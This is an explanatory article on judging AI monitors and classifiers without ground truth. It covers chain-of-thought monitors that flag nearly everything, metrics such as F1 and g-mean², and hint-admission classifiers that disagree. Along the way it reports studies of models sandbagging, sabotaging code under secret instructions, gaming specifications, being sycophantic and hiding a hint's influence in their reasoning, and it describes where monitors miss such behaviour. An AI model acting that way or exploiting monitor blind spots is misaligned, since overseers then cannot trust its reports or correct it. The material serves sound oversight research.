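# Checking a classifier's decisions when the behaviour behind its labels cannot be verified

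## What a positive label claims and what is missing

A classifier is any procedure that assigns a label to a case, such as a keyword rule, a statistical model or a general-purpose language model with written instructions. People who use one to watch or score another AI system usually call it a monitor, detector, judge or grader. Such classifiers now label far more AI behaviour than human staff could read. A label might mean that an answer was deceptive, that a system suspected it was being tested or that it checked its work. For many of these labels, nobody has the correct answers to check them against.

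Suppose an AI system solves an arithmetic problem with a calculator program. It enters 12 × 17, gets 204, enters 12 × 17 again, gets 204 again and answers 204. A classifier labels the record "the agent checked its result". The agent may have been checking, or it may have been stuck in a loop and repeating an old step, but nobody recorded which. Real classifiers work similarly. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) audits a detector that reports a re-check whenever an agent repeats an earlier calculator expression. If the agent repeats no expression but its text contains a phrase such as "double-check", the detector reports only a claim of checking.

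### What the classifier has to go on

The system in the example is a language model with a tool. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that text is the chain of thought. A trace is the written record of everything the model did in one run: its reasoning, its tool calls, the results that came back and its answer. (Some developers say "transcript" or "trajectory" for the same thing.)

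A trace combines logged events with the model's own account. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by announcing a booking, when it is the database that shows whether a reservation exists. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar mismatch within a trace, where an agent reported searching the region "Montreal" but its tool call named "Ashburn". The paper's solution is a wrapper program that sits in front of each tool and logs every call. The agent cannot tell the wrapper from the real tool and cannot write to the log. The log is therefore ground truth, meaning a record of what happened that does not depend on the classifier under test, for which tools the agent called, with what inputs and in what order. It does not provide ground truth for what the agent intended.

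The log confirms the second calculator call, but the label "checked its result" is correct only if the agent made that call in order to check. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), domain experts read agent traces step by step and attached markers from a fixed list. One marker is for an explicit attempt to validate a result, and another is for repeating tool calls without taking in new information. Either could apply to the two entries of 12 × 17, and a rule that looks only for repeated expressions cannot distinguish the two cases.

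### Three questions about one flag

A positive label raises up to three separate questions. The first is whether the label is correct, meaning that the agent really did check. The second is whether the checking caused the label or the classifier responded to something else in the trace. If the classifier also writes a reason for its label, as a language model can, the third is whether that reason affected the label. Answering yes to any one of these questions leaves the others open, though people tend to treat them as the same question.

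A label's driver is the behaviour or feature that caused the classifier to assign it. A correct label can have the wrong driver, and medical imaging provides a clear example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. A classifier trained on hospital images can therefore learn to identify collapsed lungs by detecting the drain. The drain is a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the data but isn't what the classifier is meant to detect.

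Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured how large this effect can be. In their training images, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75% of those without a collapsed lung had no drain. They then tested a standard image network on two sets of X-rays and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking). On the set where drain and disease went together, the network scored 0.995. On the set where they did not, it scored 0.23, well below chance, because it tended to rank a drained chest with no collapse above a collapsed lung with no drain. Testing on the first set alone would have shown almost nothing to correct. The patients it ranked too low were those with a collapsed lung but no drain yet, for whom a flag would be most useful.

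When Kina and Petersen rescaled the network's scores separately for images with and without a drain, AUROC was 0.73 on both sets, so the network's internal representation already contained signs of the disease in the lungs. A classifier can represent the right feature even when another feature determines the label.

A classifier's written reasons may not reveal what influenced its decisions. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six language models pick the better of two texts and give a brief reason. They attached an invented date to each text, 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the dates without changing the texts. On factual answers, the swap changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 30 percentage points, and none of its reasons mentioned a date. On creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points, and again none of the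 reasons mentioned a date.

Besides leaving out what changed the verdict, a reason can name something that hardly affected it. When the tags gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual answers, yet its choices shifted by only 3 points. These are older models and each condition had only 100 pairs of texts, so the effect sizes may be different in current systems. The same design can still be used to test those systems, by changing one irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict and the explanation change together.

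Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, found a related gap in legal reasoning. Their models named the correct legal authority for a verdict in 66.7% to 100% of cases. When the researchers kept the facts but substituted an unrelated authority, the verdict changed in 30% to 76.7% of cases on two benchmarks of court decisions. Some of the unchanged verdicts are proper, because two different rules can lead to the same outcome on the same facts, so the raw figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports, without confidence intervals, that models judging summaries often justify their decisions after the fact. A written reason is another output that needs testing and cannot replace a test of what drove the decision.

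### Two ways for ground truth to be missing

For the X-rays, the answer key records whether the lung had collapsed, but not what the classifier responded to. An investigator can still test for that by finding or making cases that differ in the suspected feature and checking whether the label changes with it.

Even this takes some work. The public X-ray collection that Kina and Petersen used has no drain labels. They took labels for a subset from earlier research, trained a second classifier on them to find drains in the remaining images, and kept only its most confident predictions. The check on the first classifier therefore depended on the second, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images. It also required someone to think of drains. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model for part of that task. The model scored 120 image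 features on how spurious each one looked, without access to drain labels.

Other labels refer to something that no log records, such as an intention or a belief. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A trace may show that an agent's statement was false, and even that the agent had read the correct figure one step earlier, but it does not record the goal. The label "aware of being tested" has the same problem because it refers to a belief. A chain of thought may well contain a sentence about being in a test, but the experiments on written reasons give reason not to treat such a sentence as a direct record of what caused the model's behaviour.

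*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this worry. It studies detectors that try to tell whether a model's stated reasoning produced its answer. Many of these intervene, for example by editing the reasoning, and record how the answer responds. *SIFT* proves that a detector which sees only those responses cannot distinguish a model whose reasoning drives its answer from one whose reasoning merely accompanies it, if both models respond identically to every intervention. Behaviour remains informative where the responses differ, and the theorem does not cover detectors that read a model's internal activity. But anyone who trains such a detector still needs a source of labelled examples.

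The label "checked its result" can be only partly verified. An experimenter who deliberately corrupts the calculator, as Adeniji and colleagues did, knows that it returned 29 instead of the correct 30, and can see that the model carried on with 30. But this does not establish whether the model checked anything.

When people can't verify the behaviour itself, they score the classifier against reference labels, which they treat as correct. These labels may come from human readers, a rule or another model. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) points out that a score against such labels may measure consistency with the labelling process more than it measures truth. For example, if the reference labels for "checked its result" came from a search for the phrase "double-check", a classifier that responds to the same phrase would score very well.

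### Counting the errors

Suppose we knew that the agent had checked its result in exactly 20 of 100 traces, and which 20 they were.

| | Agent checked | Agent did not check | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier flags the trace | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
| Classifier leaves it unflagged | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all traces that have a real check, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of traces with a real check that the classifier flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged traces that have a real check, 15 of 25, or 60%. Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of traces without a real check that the classifier leaves unflagged, 70 of 80, or 87.5%.

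F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

In terms of the counts in the table, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), or 30/45, where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula does not include the 70 true negatives. If we added 900 traces in which the agent did not check, and the classifier correctly gave none of them a positive label, specificity would rise to 970 of 980, about 99%, while F1 would stay at 0.67.

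F1 also depends on the base rate. Suppose recall stays at 75% and specificity at 87.5%, but 60 of 100 traces contain a check. The classifier now flags 45 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. Precision rises to 90% and F1 to 0.82, although the classifier's error rates on both kinds of trace are unchanged. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same pattern for labellers who follow a majority label with a fixed probability. Their expected precision and F1 rise with the share of positives, but their recall does not. When positives are common, a classifier that flags every trace can have a respectable F1 with a specificity of zero.

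Without ground truth, only the table's last column is known, which gives 25 flagged traces and 75 unflagged ones. The split of the 25 into 15 true positives and 10 false positives is unknown. Even the complete table would show only whether the labels are correct, not why the classifier assigned them. It could have flagged any number of the 15 true positives because of a stock phrase that happened to accompany a real check.

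### Ways to judge the labels anyway

One approach is to list alternative explanations for a flag. The agent may not have checked, or it may have checked but something else triggered the label, such as a loop, a stock phrase, or the length of the trace. The investigator then finds or builds cases that separate the rival feature from the behaviour, with only one of them present, much as the two sets of X-rays did.

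Comparing specificity with F1 can reveal that a classifier labels too many cases positive. False positives lower specificity, but F1 can stay high when positives are common. The comparison needs reference labels for both positives and negatives, and any errors in those labels affect the result.

In a manual audit, people read a sample of traces and decide whether the evidence supports the labels. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they chose the sample and whether two careful readers would agree on what counts as a check.

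Running several classifiers over the same traces shows how much a result depends on the choice of classifier. Cohen's kappa measures how much two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce. High agreement is limited evidence that the labels are correct, because classifiers that respond to the same shortcut will make the same mistakes.

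## Monitors that predict when a model will stop reasoning

A bias towards positive labels is easiest to see on a task where researchers know the answers. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) includes such a task among nine on which reading a model's chain of thought tends to fall short. A monitor reads the opening part of a chain of thought, called a prefix, and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reasoning model is Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the monitor is OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

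Predicting when Qwen3-32B will stop reasoning is hard because the model often keeps going after it reaches an answer. On a puzzle about ice-cream orders, it got 16, then checked itself 13 times before answering and got the same result each time. Its chain of thought repeats "Therefore, the answer is 16" many times, so that sentence is a poor sign that the reasoning is about to end.

### Labels from fifty continuations

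A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a single continuation may not be typical. Ivanova and colleagues therefore ran Qwen3-32B 50 times from the end of each prefix and recorded where it first produced the marker that closes its reasoning. They labelled a prefix "yes" if at least 45 of the 50 continuations produced the marker between tokens 20 and 60, and "no" if at least 45 produced it after token 200 or not at all. They discarded every other prefix. The lower limit of 20 excludes prefixes in which the model was already finishing its reasoning.

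Nobody has to interpret the text to produce these labels, and another team with the same model could regenerate them. They are ground truth about what Qwen3-32B does from a given point. The researchers say the upper limit of 60 ensures that the model "genuinely intends to stop soon", but the counts don't establish intention. Because the mixed cases were discarded, the test contains only prefixes whose outcome was nearly settled, so chance in the continuation cannot explain a monitor's errors.

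The test set has 58 prefixes from maths puzzles, half of them positive. To make it difficult, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark the passages where Qwen3-32B states a final answer, and they cut every candidate prefix just before such a passage, so the negatives also look as if they are about to end. They also kept the least obvious positive when a chain of thought had several.

### Monitors that nearly always predicted a stop

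The researchers tried four versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor. Zero-shot monitors get only a description of the task, while few-shot monitors also get a few labelled examples. Each kind has a binary version, which outputs yes or no, and a confidence version, which outputs a score from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the scores to labels with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. They chose thresholds and examples once from maths puzzles like those in the test and once from graduate chemistry questions, to see whether a monitor set up on one subject would work on another.

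| GPT-5.2 monitor | Share flagged, set up on maths | Share flagged, set up on chemistry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot, binary | 97% | no set-up data |
| Few-shot, binary | 100% | 100% |
| Zero-shot, confidence | 76% | 93% |
| Few-shot, confidence | 67% | 93% |

The correct share was 50%. The researchers report that the bias survived repeated attempts to remove it.

The flagged share alone puts a ceiling on specificity. Suppose a classifier flags a share q of all cases and the base rate is p. In the best case, everything it leaves unflagged is a true negative, so

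specificity ≤ (1 − q) / (1 − p)

The ceiling is 0.03 / 0.50, or 6%, for the zero-shot binary monitor, 14% for both confidence monitors set up on chemistry, and zero for the few-shot binary monitor. The calculation requires an estimate of the base rate but no answer for any individual case, so it can also be used on labels such as "aware of being tested" if someone can defend an estimate of their base rate.

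These percentages are rough because there are only 29 negatives. A monitor that gets none of them right could still have a true specificity of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty makes small differences between monitors meaningless, but a monitor that flags everything is still poor at recognising negatives.

Probes, which are much simpler classifiers, did far better on the same 58 prefixes. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The researchers trained three kinds of probe on Qwen3-32B's activations. All three had an AUROC above 0.90 even when the training data contained no maths, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 for the confidence monitors in the maths setting. *How Much is Left?* (2026) suggests one reason for the gap. Its probes accurately predicted from a model's activations how many tokens remained in an answer,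 and the estimate jumped upwards when the model wrote a word such as "Wait".

Activations can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier that used only the text also beat GPT-5.2. The words therefore contained a usable signal that the monitors did not use. The classifier used TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in others.

The comparison is uneven because the probes and the word-frequency classifier learned from 46,160 labelled prefixes, while GPT-5.2 had at most a few examples. The researchers could label the prefixes easily by their distance from a known stopping point. Ivanova and colleagues also tested only one monitor model, at medium reasoning effort and with several prompts, and they do not claim that no language model could do the task.

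The researchers looked for tasks on which language models fail, so these tasks are not a fair sample of what monitors do. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, an earlier version of the study with five tasks, acknowledges that current models often suffice for simpler detection problems. But *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later version with nine tasks, found that human reviewers and monitors with optimised prompts frequently did no better than chance. A manual audit of the flags on tasks like these might well have approved the wrong ones.

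### What F1 gives a classifier that always says yes

Consider a classifier that labels every case positive. It catches every true positive, so its recall is 1. The share of its flags that are correct is just the base rate p, so its precision is p. Putting both into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 score of 0.667 at a base rate of 50% and 0.947 at 90%. A score of 0.947 would look excellent in a results table, even though the classifier ignores its input and has a specificity of zero.

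Ivanova and colleagues therefore scored their classifiers by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by specificity. The always-yes classifier scores 1 × 0 = 0 at any base rate. A classifier that flags at random with probability q catches a fraction q of the positives and clears a fraction 1 − q of the negatives, so it scores q(1 − q). The highest score random guessing can get is 0.25, from a coin flip (q = 0.5).

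A monitor that almost always gives the same answer does little better than a constant one. Suppose there are 100 positives and 100 negatives, and a monitor has a recall of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.04. It flags 98 of the positives and 96 of the negatives, or 97% of all cases, the same share as the zero-shot binary monitor. Its F1 is 2 × 98 / (2 × 98 + 96 + 2) = 0.667, the same as the always-yes classifier's. Its g-mean² is 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.039.

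| Classifier | Base rate | F1 | Specificity | g-mean² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always yes | 50% | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes | 90% | 0.947 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-constant (illustrative) | 50% | 0.667 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always no | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

F1 ranks the always-yes classifier above the coin flip, and g-mean² ranks it below. The classifier in the last row never flags anything and still has perfect specificity, which is the reason not to report specificity alone.

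A monitor with a g-mean² below 0.25 may still have learned something, because the score depends on the threshold as well as on how well the monitor ranks cases. At a base rate of 50%, a monitor that flags 93% of cases leaves at most 14% of the negatives unflagged, so it can score at most 0.14 even if its ranking is perfect. A different threshold might make better use of the ranking. In another task from the same study, classifiers predict whether the model Gemma 3 27B will use a shutdown command after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Probes had a higher g-mean² than the confidence monitors but a similar AUROC, so the researchers attribute the difference to the thresholds. On the stopping task, the monitors had a poor threshold and also ranked the cases poorly.

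### Where the negatives come from

The metric used in this study comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025), which adapted it for comparing models. It measures how well a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. F1 would not compare models fairly because it changes with the base rate, and some models cheat more often than others.

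The base rate can distort F1 greatly. A monitor with a recall and a specificity of 0.99 has a g-mean² of 0.98 at any base rate. If only 1% of cases are positive, half of its flags are false and its F1 is 0.66, about what the always-yes classifier gets on balanced data. That F1 is a misleading description of the monitor, but anyone reviewing its flags needs to know that half are wrong. g-mean² does not reflect this, so a team deploying the monitor should also estimate its precision at the base rate they expect.

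Measuring specificity requires genuine negatives, and Guan and colleagues had trouble getting them in all three of their kinds of test. One kind uses problems that experts believe a model can solve only with one of a few known theorems. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor looks for one of those theorems in the model's reasoning. A wrong answer can't serve as a negative, because the model may have applied the right theorem and then made an arithmetic mistake. The researchers therefore set specificity to 1 for these tests, which reduces g-mean² to recall. A monitor that always answers yes would then get a perfect score, so they wrote a separate set of negatives by hand to check for that.

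In another kind of test, the reference label comes from the outcome. For example, an agent might receive a secret instruction to sabotage a codebase, and the label records whether it did. Monitors often flagged agents that tried to carry out the secret task and failed. The reference labels counted those flags as false positives, although the monitors had arguably detected something real. The researchers removed some of the ambiguous cases as a short-term fix. Low specificity accounted for most of the weak scores in these tests, and because specificity depends on the reference labels as well as the classifier, a good part of the apparent over-flagging could have come from faulty labels.

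The third kind changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint that a Stanford professor favours answer D, and asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. Nobody can tell this for a single response, since the model might have chosen D anyway. The researchers instead compare how often it chooses D with and without the hint. Provided that the hint makes D more likely overall, the smallest share of D answers that the hint can have caused is

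R = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

They then give the monitor full credit for recall if it flags at least that share. In one of their examples, the model guesses among four options without the hint, so it picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. R is (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85, or 71%, but the hint actually caused 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the D answers. A monitor could therefore earn full credit while catching only three quarters of the answers the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that this credit is in general an upper bound on true recall, and that collecting more samples may not close the gap.

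These tests also have two sets of negatives, one from each version of the prompt. A monitor could do well on negatives from the prompt without the hint, fail on those from the prompt with it, and still have a decent combined specificity. Guan and colleagues therefore compute specificity separately for each set and multiply the recall credit by the geometric mean of the two specificities, which is close to zero if either one is.

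OpenAI published its code and most of the datasets in April 2026 and promised to report the scores in the documents accompanying its future reasoning models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a mistake in the earlier results. In tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), g-mean² had fallen late in one model's training, as if its reasoning had become harder to monitor, but the model had almost stopped sandbagging by then. With 30 samples for each version of a prompt, some problems seemed to show an effect by chance, and the monitor's recall fell because it did not detect behaviour that was not there.

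They fix this by using 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score. They now also withhold the result if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, and that rule removes the apparent decline. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the same metric with the same split.

Even with sound labels, g-mean² depends on both the monitor and the model it observes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports scores for the same model on the same task of 0.31 with GPT-5.6-luna as the monitor and 0.03 with the older GPT-4.1-mini.

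A specificity figure also applies only to negatives like the ones tested. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in their evaluations, though they have not calibrated for such traffic. The stopping task uses deliberately hard negatives, so GPT-5.2 might do much better on easier ones, such as prefixes cut in the middle of a calculation.

That comparison would also help explain the bias, which the flagged shares alone cannot. GPT-5.2 may assume that the reasoning is over when the model is about to state its answer. Every prefix in the test ends just before the answer is stated, so a monitor using this cue would flag nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 may instead expect any model to stop soon after finding an answer, or the wording of the prompt may make it more likely to answer yes. If the flagged share dropped sharply on prefixes cut off mid-calculation, the approaching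 answer would be the most likely cause.

### Length as a substitute for the real signal

A classifier can also do well on this task by relying on prefix length. Prefixes from which Qwen3-32B reliably stops are longer on average because they come later in its reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives are longer than 3,000 tokens. A rule that flags every prefix above that length has a recall of 0.8, a specificity of 0.8 and a g-mean² of 0.64. Neither F1 nor g-mean² would show that the rule uses only length and not what the model wrote.

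Ivanova and colleagues sorted the validation and test prefixes into bands of 500 tokens and balanced the positives and negatives within each band, so a prefix's length gives almost no information about its label. A classifier that relied on length would score roughly at chance, so length cannot account for the probes' AUROC of over 0.90. They also balanced the labels for each puzzle, to within one case, because some puzzles lead to more positives than others and a classifier could learn to recognise those puzzles.

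Balancing works only for shortcuts somebody has thought of. In another of the nine tasks, monitors had to tell whether Qwen3-32B had followed a professor's hint or worked out the answer itself. In early versions, the hint could point to a wrong answer, and monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96. A strong model could often succeed just by checking whether Qwen's answer was right, which is easy for it to do. The researchers changed the hints so they always pointed to the correct answer.

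The sycophancy task, in which classifiers had to tell whether Qwen3-32B had agreed with a user only because the user stated an opinion, still contained a shortcut. A baseline that measured only how undecided the model was during its reasoning scored 0.83, competitive with the best methods. The label may therefore partly reflect uncertainty that the user's opinion resolved. Researchers would need to search systematically to find shortcuts they don't already suspect.

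### Counting misses and false alarms separately

Multiplying recall by specificity hides which of the two is low, since a monitor with recall of 0.9 and specificity of 0.4 gets the same score as one with those values swapped. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. Its miss rate is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag (1 minus recall), and its false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags (1 minus specificity). The benchmark has 3,010 cases in pairs, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same task, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising which tasks tend to produce misbehaviour.

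Across 22 language models, miss rates and false alarm rates had a correlation of −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Miss rates ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were among the models with few misses and moderately more false alarms, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged benign responses especially often. The correlation is only moderate, and some models were worse than others on both rates, so how readily monitors flag responses does not explain every difference between them.

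The monitors' errors also depended on their instructions. In one condition, monitors had to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. They missed fewer plain safety violations, such as insecure code or compliance with a harmful request, but raised far more false alarms on them. Yang and colleagues suspect that asking for evidence encourages a monitor to over-interpret whatever it can quote. The requirement helped little with sycophancy and bias, where monitors still missed many cases and raised few false alarms. A model's tendency to answer yes can therefore vary with its instructions and the kind of misbehaviour, and one overall score could hide opposite errors on different kinds.

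The reference labels vary in quality. For specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is scored, two experts had to agree that it had occurred. For sycophancy and bias, the researchers added a misleading cue to the question. They labelled a response as misbehaviour if it gave the wrong answer that the cue suggested, and as benign if it gave the right one. But a model can reach that wrong answer without being influenced by the cue, and a monitor that solves the question itself can tell the two kinds of response apart without detecting any influence. Ivanova and colleagues prevented monitors from doing this in their own hint task.

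Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to be a better monitor. Training it on insecure code cut its miss rate on similar cases from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false alarm rate of 0.03, but its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 0.86. Training it on question-answering examples of sycophancy and bias produced low miss rates almost everywhere, but false alarm rates between 0.64 and 0.93. At the upper end of that range, the monitor is close to the always-yes classifier. On paired cases, a monitor with no misses and a false alarm rate of 0.93 has an F1 of 0.68, higher than the 0.58 of a monitor that misses 59% of misbehaviour and never raises a false alarm. Their g-mean² scores are in the opposite order, at 0.07 and 0.41.

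## Three classifiers that disagree about whether a model admitted using a hint

Ivanova and colleagues could score their monitors against what Qwen3-32B went on to do, but researchers have no such record for checking whether a model's reasoning admits that a hint changed its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers over the same 10,276 chains of thought to test how much the measured admission rate depends on the classifier. The rate was 74.4% with a keyword rule, 82.6% with a pipeline that adds a panel of language models to that rule, and 69.7% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge.

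Researchers usually call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. Young's classifiers check only whether the text acknowledges the hint as a factor in the answer.

### What the hint experiment establishes

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how the traces came about. Twelve open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The five hints that added text were:

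- a Stanford professor's opinion (sycophancy)
- the model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency)
- an answer key inside data tags (metadata)
- the answer that an automatic grader expects (grader)
- an answer key obtained without authorisation (unethical)

All the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. The data included a trace if the model changed its answer to that option.

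We can therefore be certain that the answer moved to the hinted option, but less certain that the hint caused the move, because an unsure model may change its answer between runs anyway. Young ran each question only once without a hint, at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable. A sixth manipulation gives a rough idea of how often such changes happen. It added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first, yet answers moved to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs (3%). If the same number of changes happened by chance under the other hints, they would make up 9% of the sycophancy cases and 29% of the consistency cases. The true shares may be lower, since some models may favour the first option.

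Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested this directly on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They collected problems that the model got wrong without a hint and right with one. When they ran those problems again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. They used a more random setting than Young, and their hints pointed to the correct answer, which a model can more easily reach unaided than one particular wrong answer. The share in Young's data is therefore probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it.

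### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Even if the hint changed the answer, a classifier still has to decide whether the text admits it. The keyword rule labels a trace positive if it matches any of 38 patterns, such as "professor" followed by "believes". The pipeline accepts every match and sends only the remaining traces to three language models, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which decide by majority vote. They are told to say yes if the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning uses it as evidence, defers to it or lets it override the model's own analysis. They are told to say no if the text mentions the hint only to dismiss it or to check the answer independently. Sonnet judged all 10,276 traces using the same instructions.

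In one of Young's examples, the reasoning mentions that a professor suggested B, introduces a careful analysis of the chemistry and arrives at B. The keyword rule labels this an admission because the text mentions the professor. Sonnet labels it negative because the text presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Young finds both readings defensible, and which one is more useful depends on the purpose. A mention is enough to alert someone that a hint was present, but judging whether the explanation is honest about the hint's role requires evidence that the answer depended on it. If the model switched to B only after seeing the hint, its explanation based on chemistry may be misleading.

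Young attributes the disagreement between the classifiers to these two definitions, but the definitions cannot explain all of it. The pipeline labelled 1,791 traces negative, all of which had no keyword match and no positive vote from a majority of the panel. Sonnet had the same instructions as the panel, so both were answering the same question, but Sonnet labelled 722 of those traces (40%) positive.

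The panel and Sonnet may disagree partly because they were given different excerpts. Young cut the reasoning to 4,000 characters for the panel and 8,000 for Sonnet, keeping the beginning and the end. Median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, and a token is roughly four characters of English, so many traces exceeded both limits. Sonnet may also over-interpret vague wording. In another of Young's examples, the model writes that it prefers an option because it fits "the expected format", and Sonnet counts this as a reference to the metadata tags.

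The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

The gap is widest for sycophancy and consistency. A model can easily mention a professor or an earlier answer and then present its own argument, and the two definitions differ on such text. The classifiers can disagree on many individual traces even when the gap is small. For the grader hint, they disagree on 543 traces, or 19%, but their rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points because the disagreements in the two directions mostly cancel out.

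Young also gives keyword rates for each kind of hint. Weighted by the number of traces, those rates average about 82%, but the reported overall rate is 74.4%, so at least one of the two must be wrong. This makes it unclear whether the panel raised the keyword rule's rate by eight percentage points or by less than one. The counts for the pipeline and Sonnet do match their overall rates, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

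The choice of classifier can change which hint looks the most openly acknowledged. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched nearly the same cases for keywords, separately in the reasoning and in the answer that a user would see. By this measure, the professor's hint was the most openly acknowledged, with keywords in both places in 58.8% of cases and in neither in only 2.4%. With Sonnet as the classifier, the same hint has the second-lowest admission rate of the five hints.

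### Measuring the disagreement

The disagreement over sycophancy hints comes down to four counts:

| | Sonnet: admits the hint | Sonnet: does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline: admits the hint | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: does not | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The two classifiers agree on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 traces, or 56.5%. They would agree on many traces even if their labels were unrelated, because both say yes more often than no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

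κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The pipeline says yes to 97.2% of the traces and Sonnet to 53.9%. If their labels were independent, both would say yes with probability 0.972 × 0.539 = 0.524 and both would say no with probability 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.013. That makes p_e 0.537, and

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value of 0.06 here is low almost entirely because the two classifiers label such different shares of traces positive. The pipeline labelled 97.2% positive and Sonnet 53.9%, so they had to disagree on at least 43.3% of traces, and they disagreed on 43.5%. At those rates, kappa could not have exceeded 0.064. If the labels were independent, about 30 of Sonnet's positives would have been among the pipeline's negatives, but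 only 2 were. The pipeline also labelled positive nearly every trace that Sonnet did, as we would expect if Sonnet applied a stricter version of the same test.

McNemar's test asks whether two classifiers say yes at different rates on the same cases. It uses only the cases on which they disagree. If b is the number that only the first labels positive and c the number that only the second does, the statistic is

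χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For the sycophancy hints, the statistic is (883 − 2)² / 885 ≈ 877. If the two classifiers accepted traces at the same underlying rate, a value above 10.8 would occur less than one time in a thousand. The test would not detect balanced disagreement. If each classifier had accepted 500 traces that the other rejected, the statistic would be zero despite 1,000 conflicting labels.

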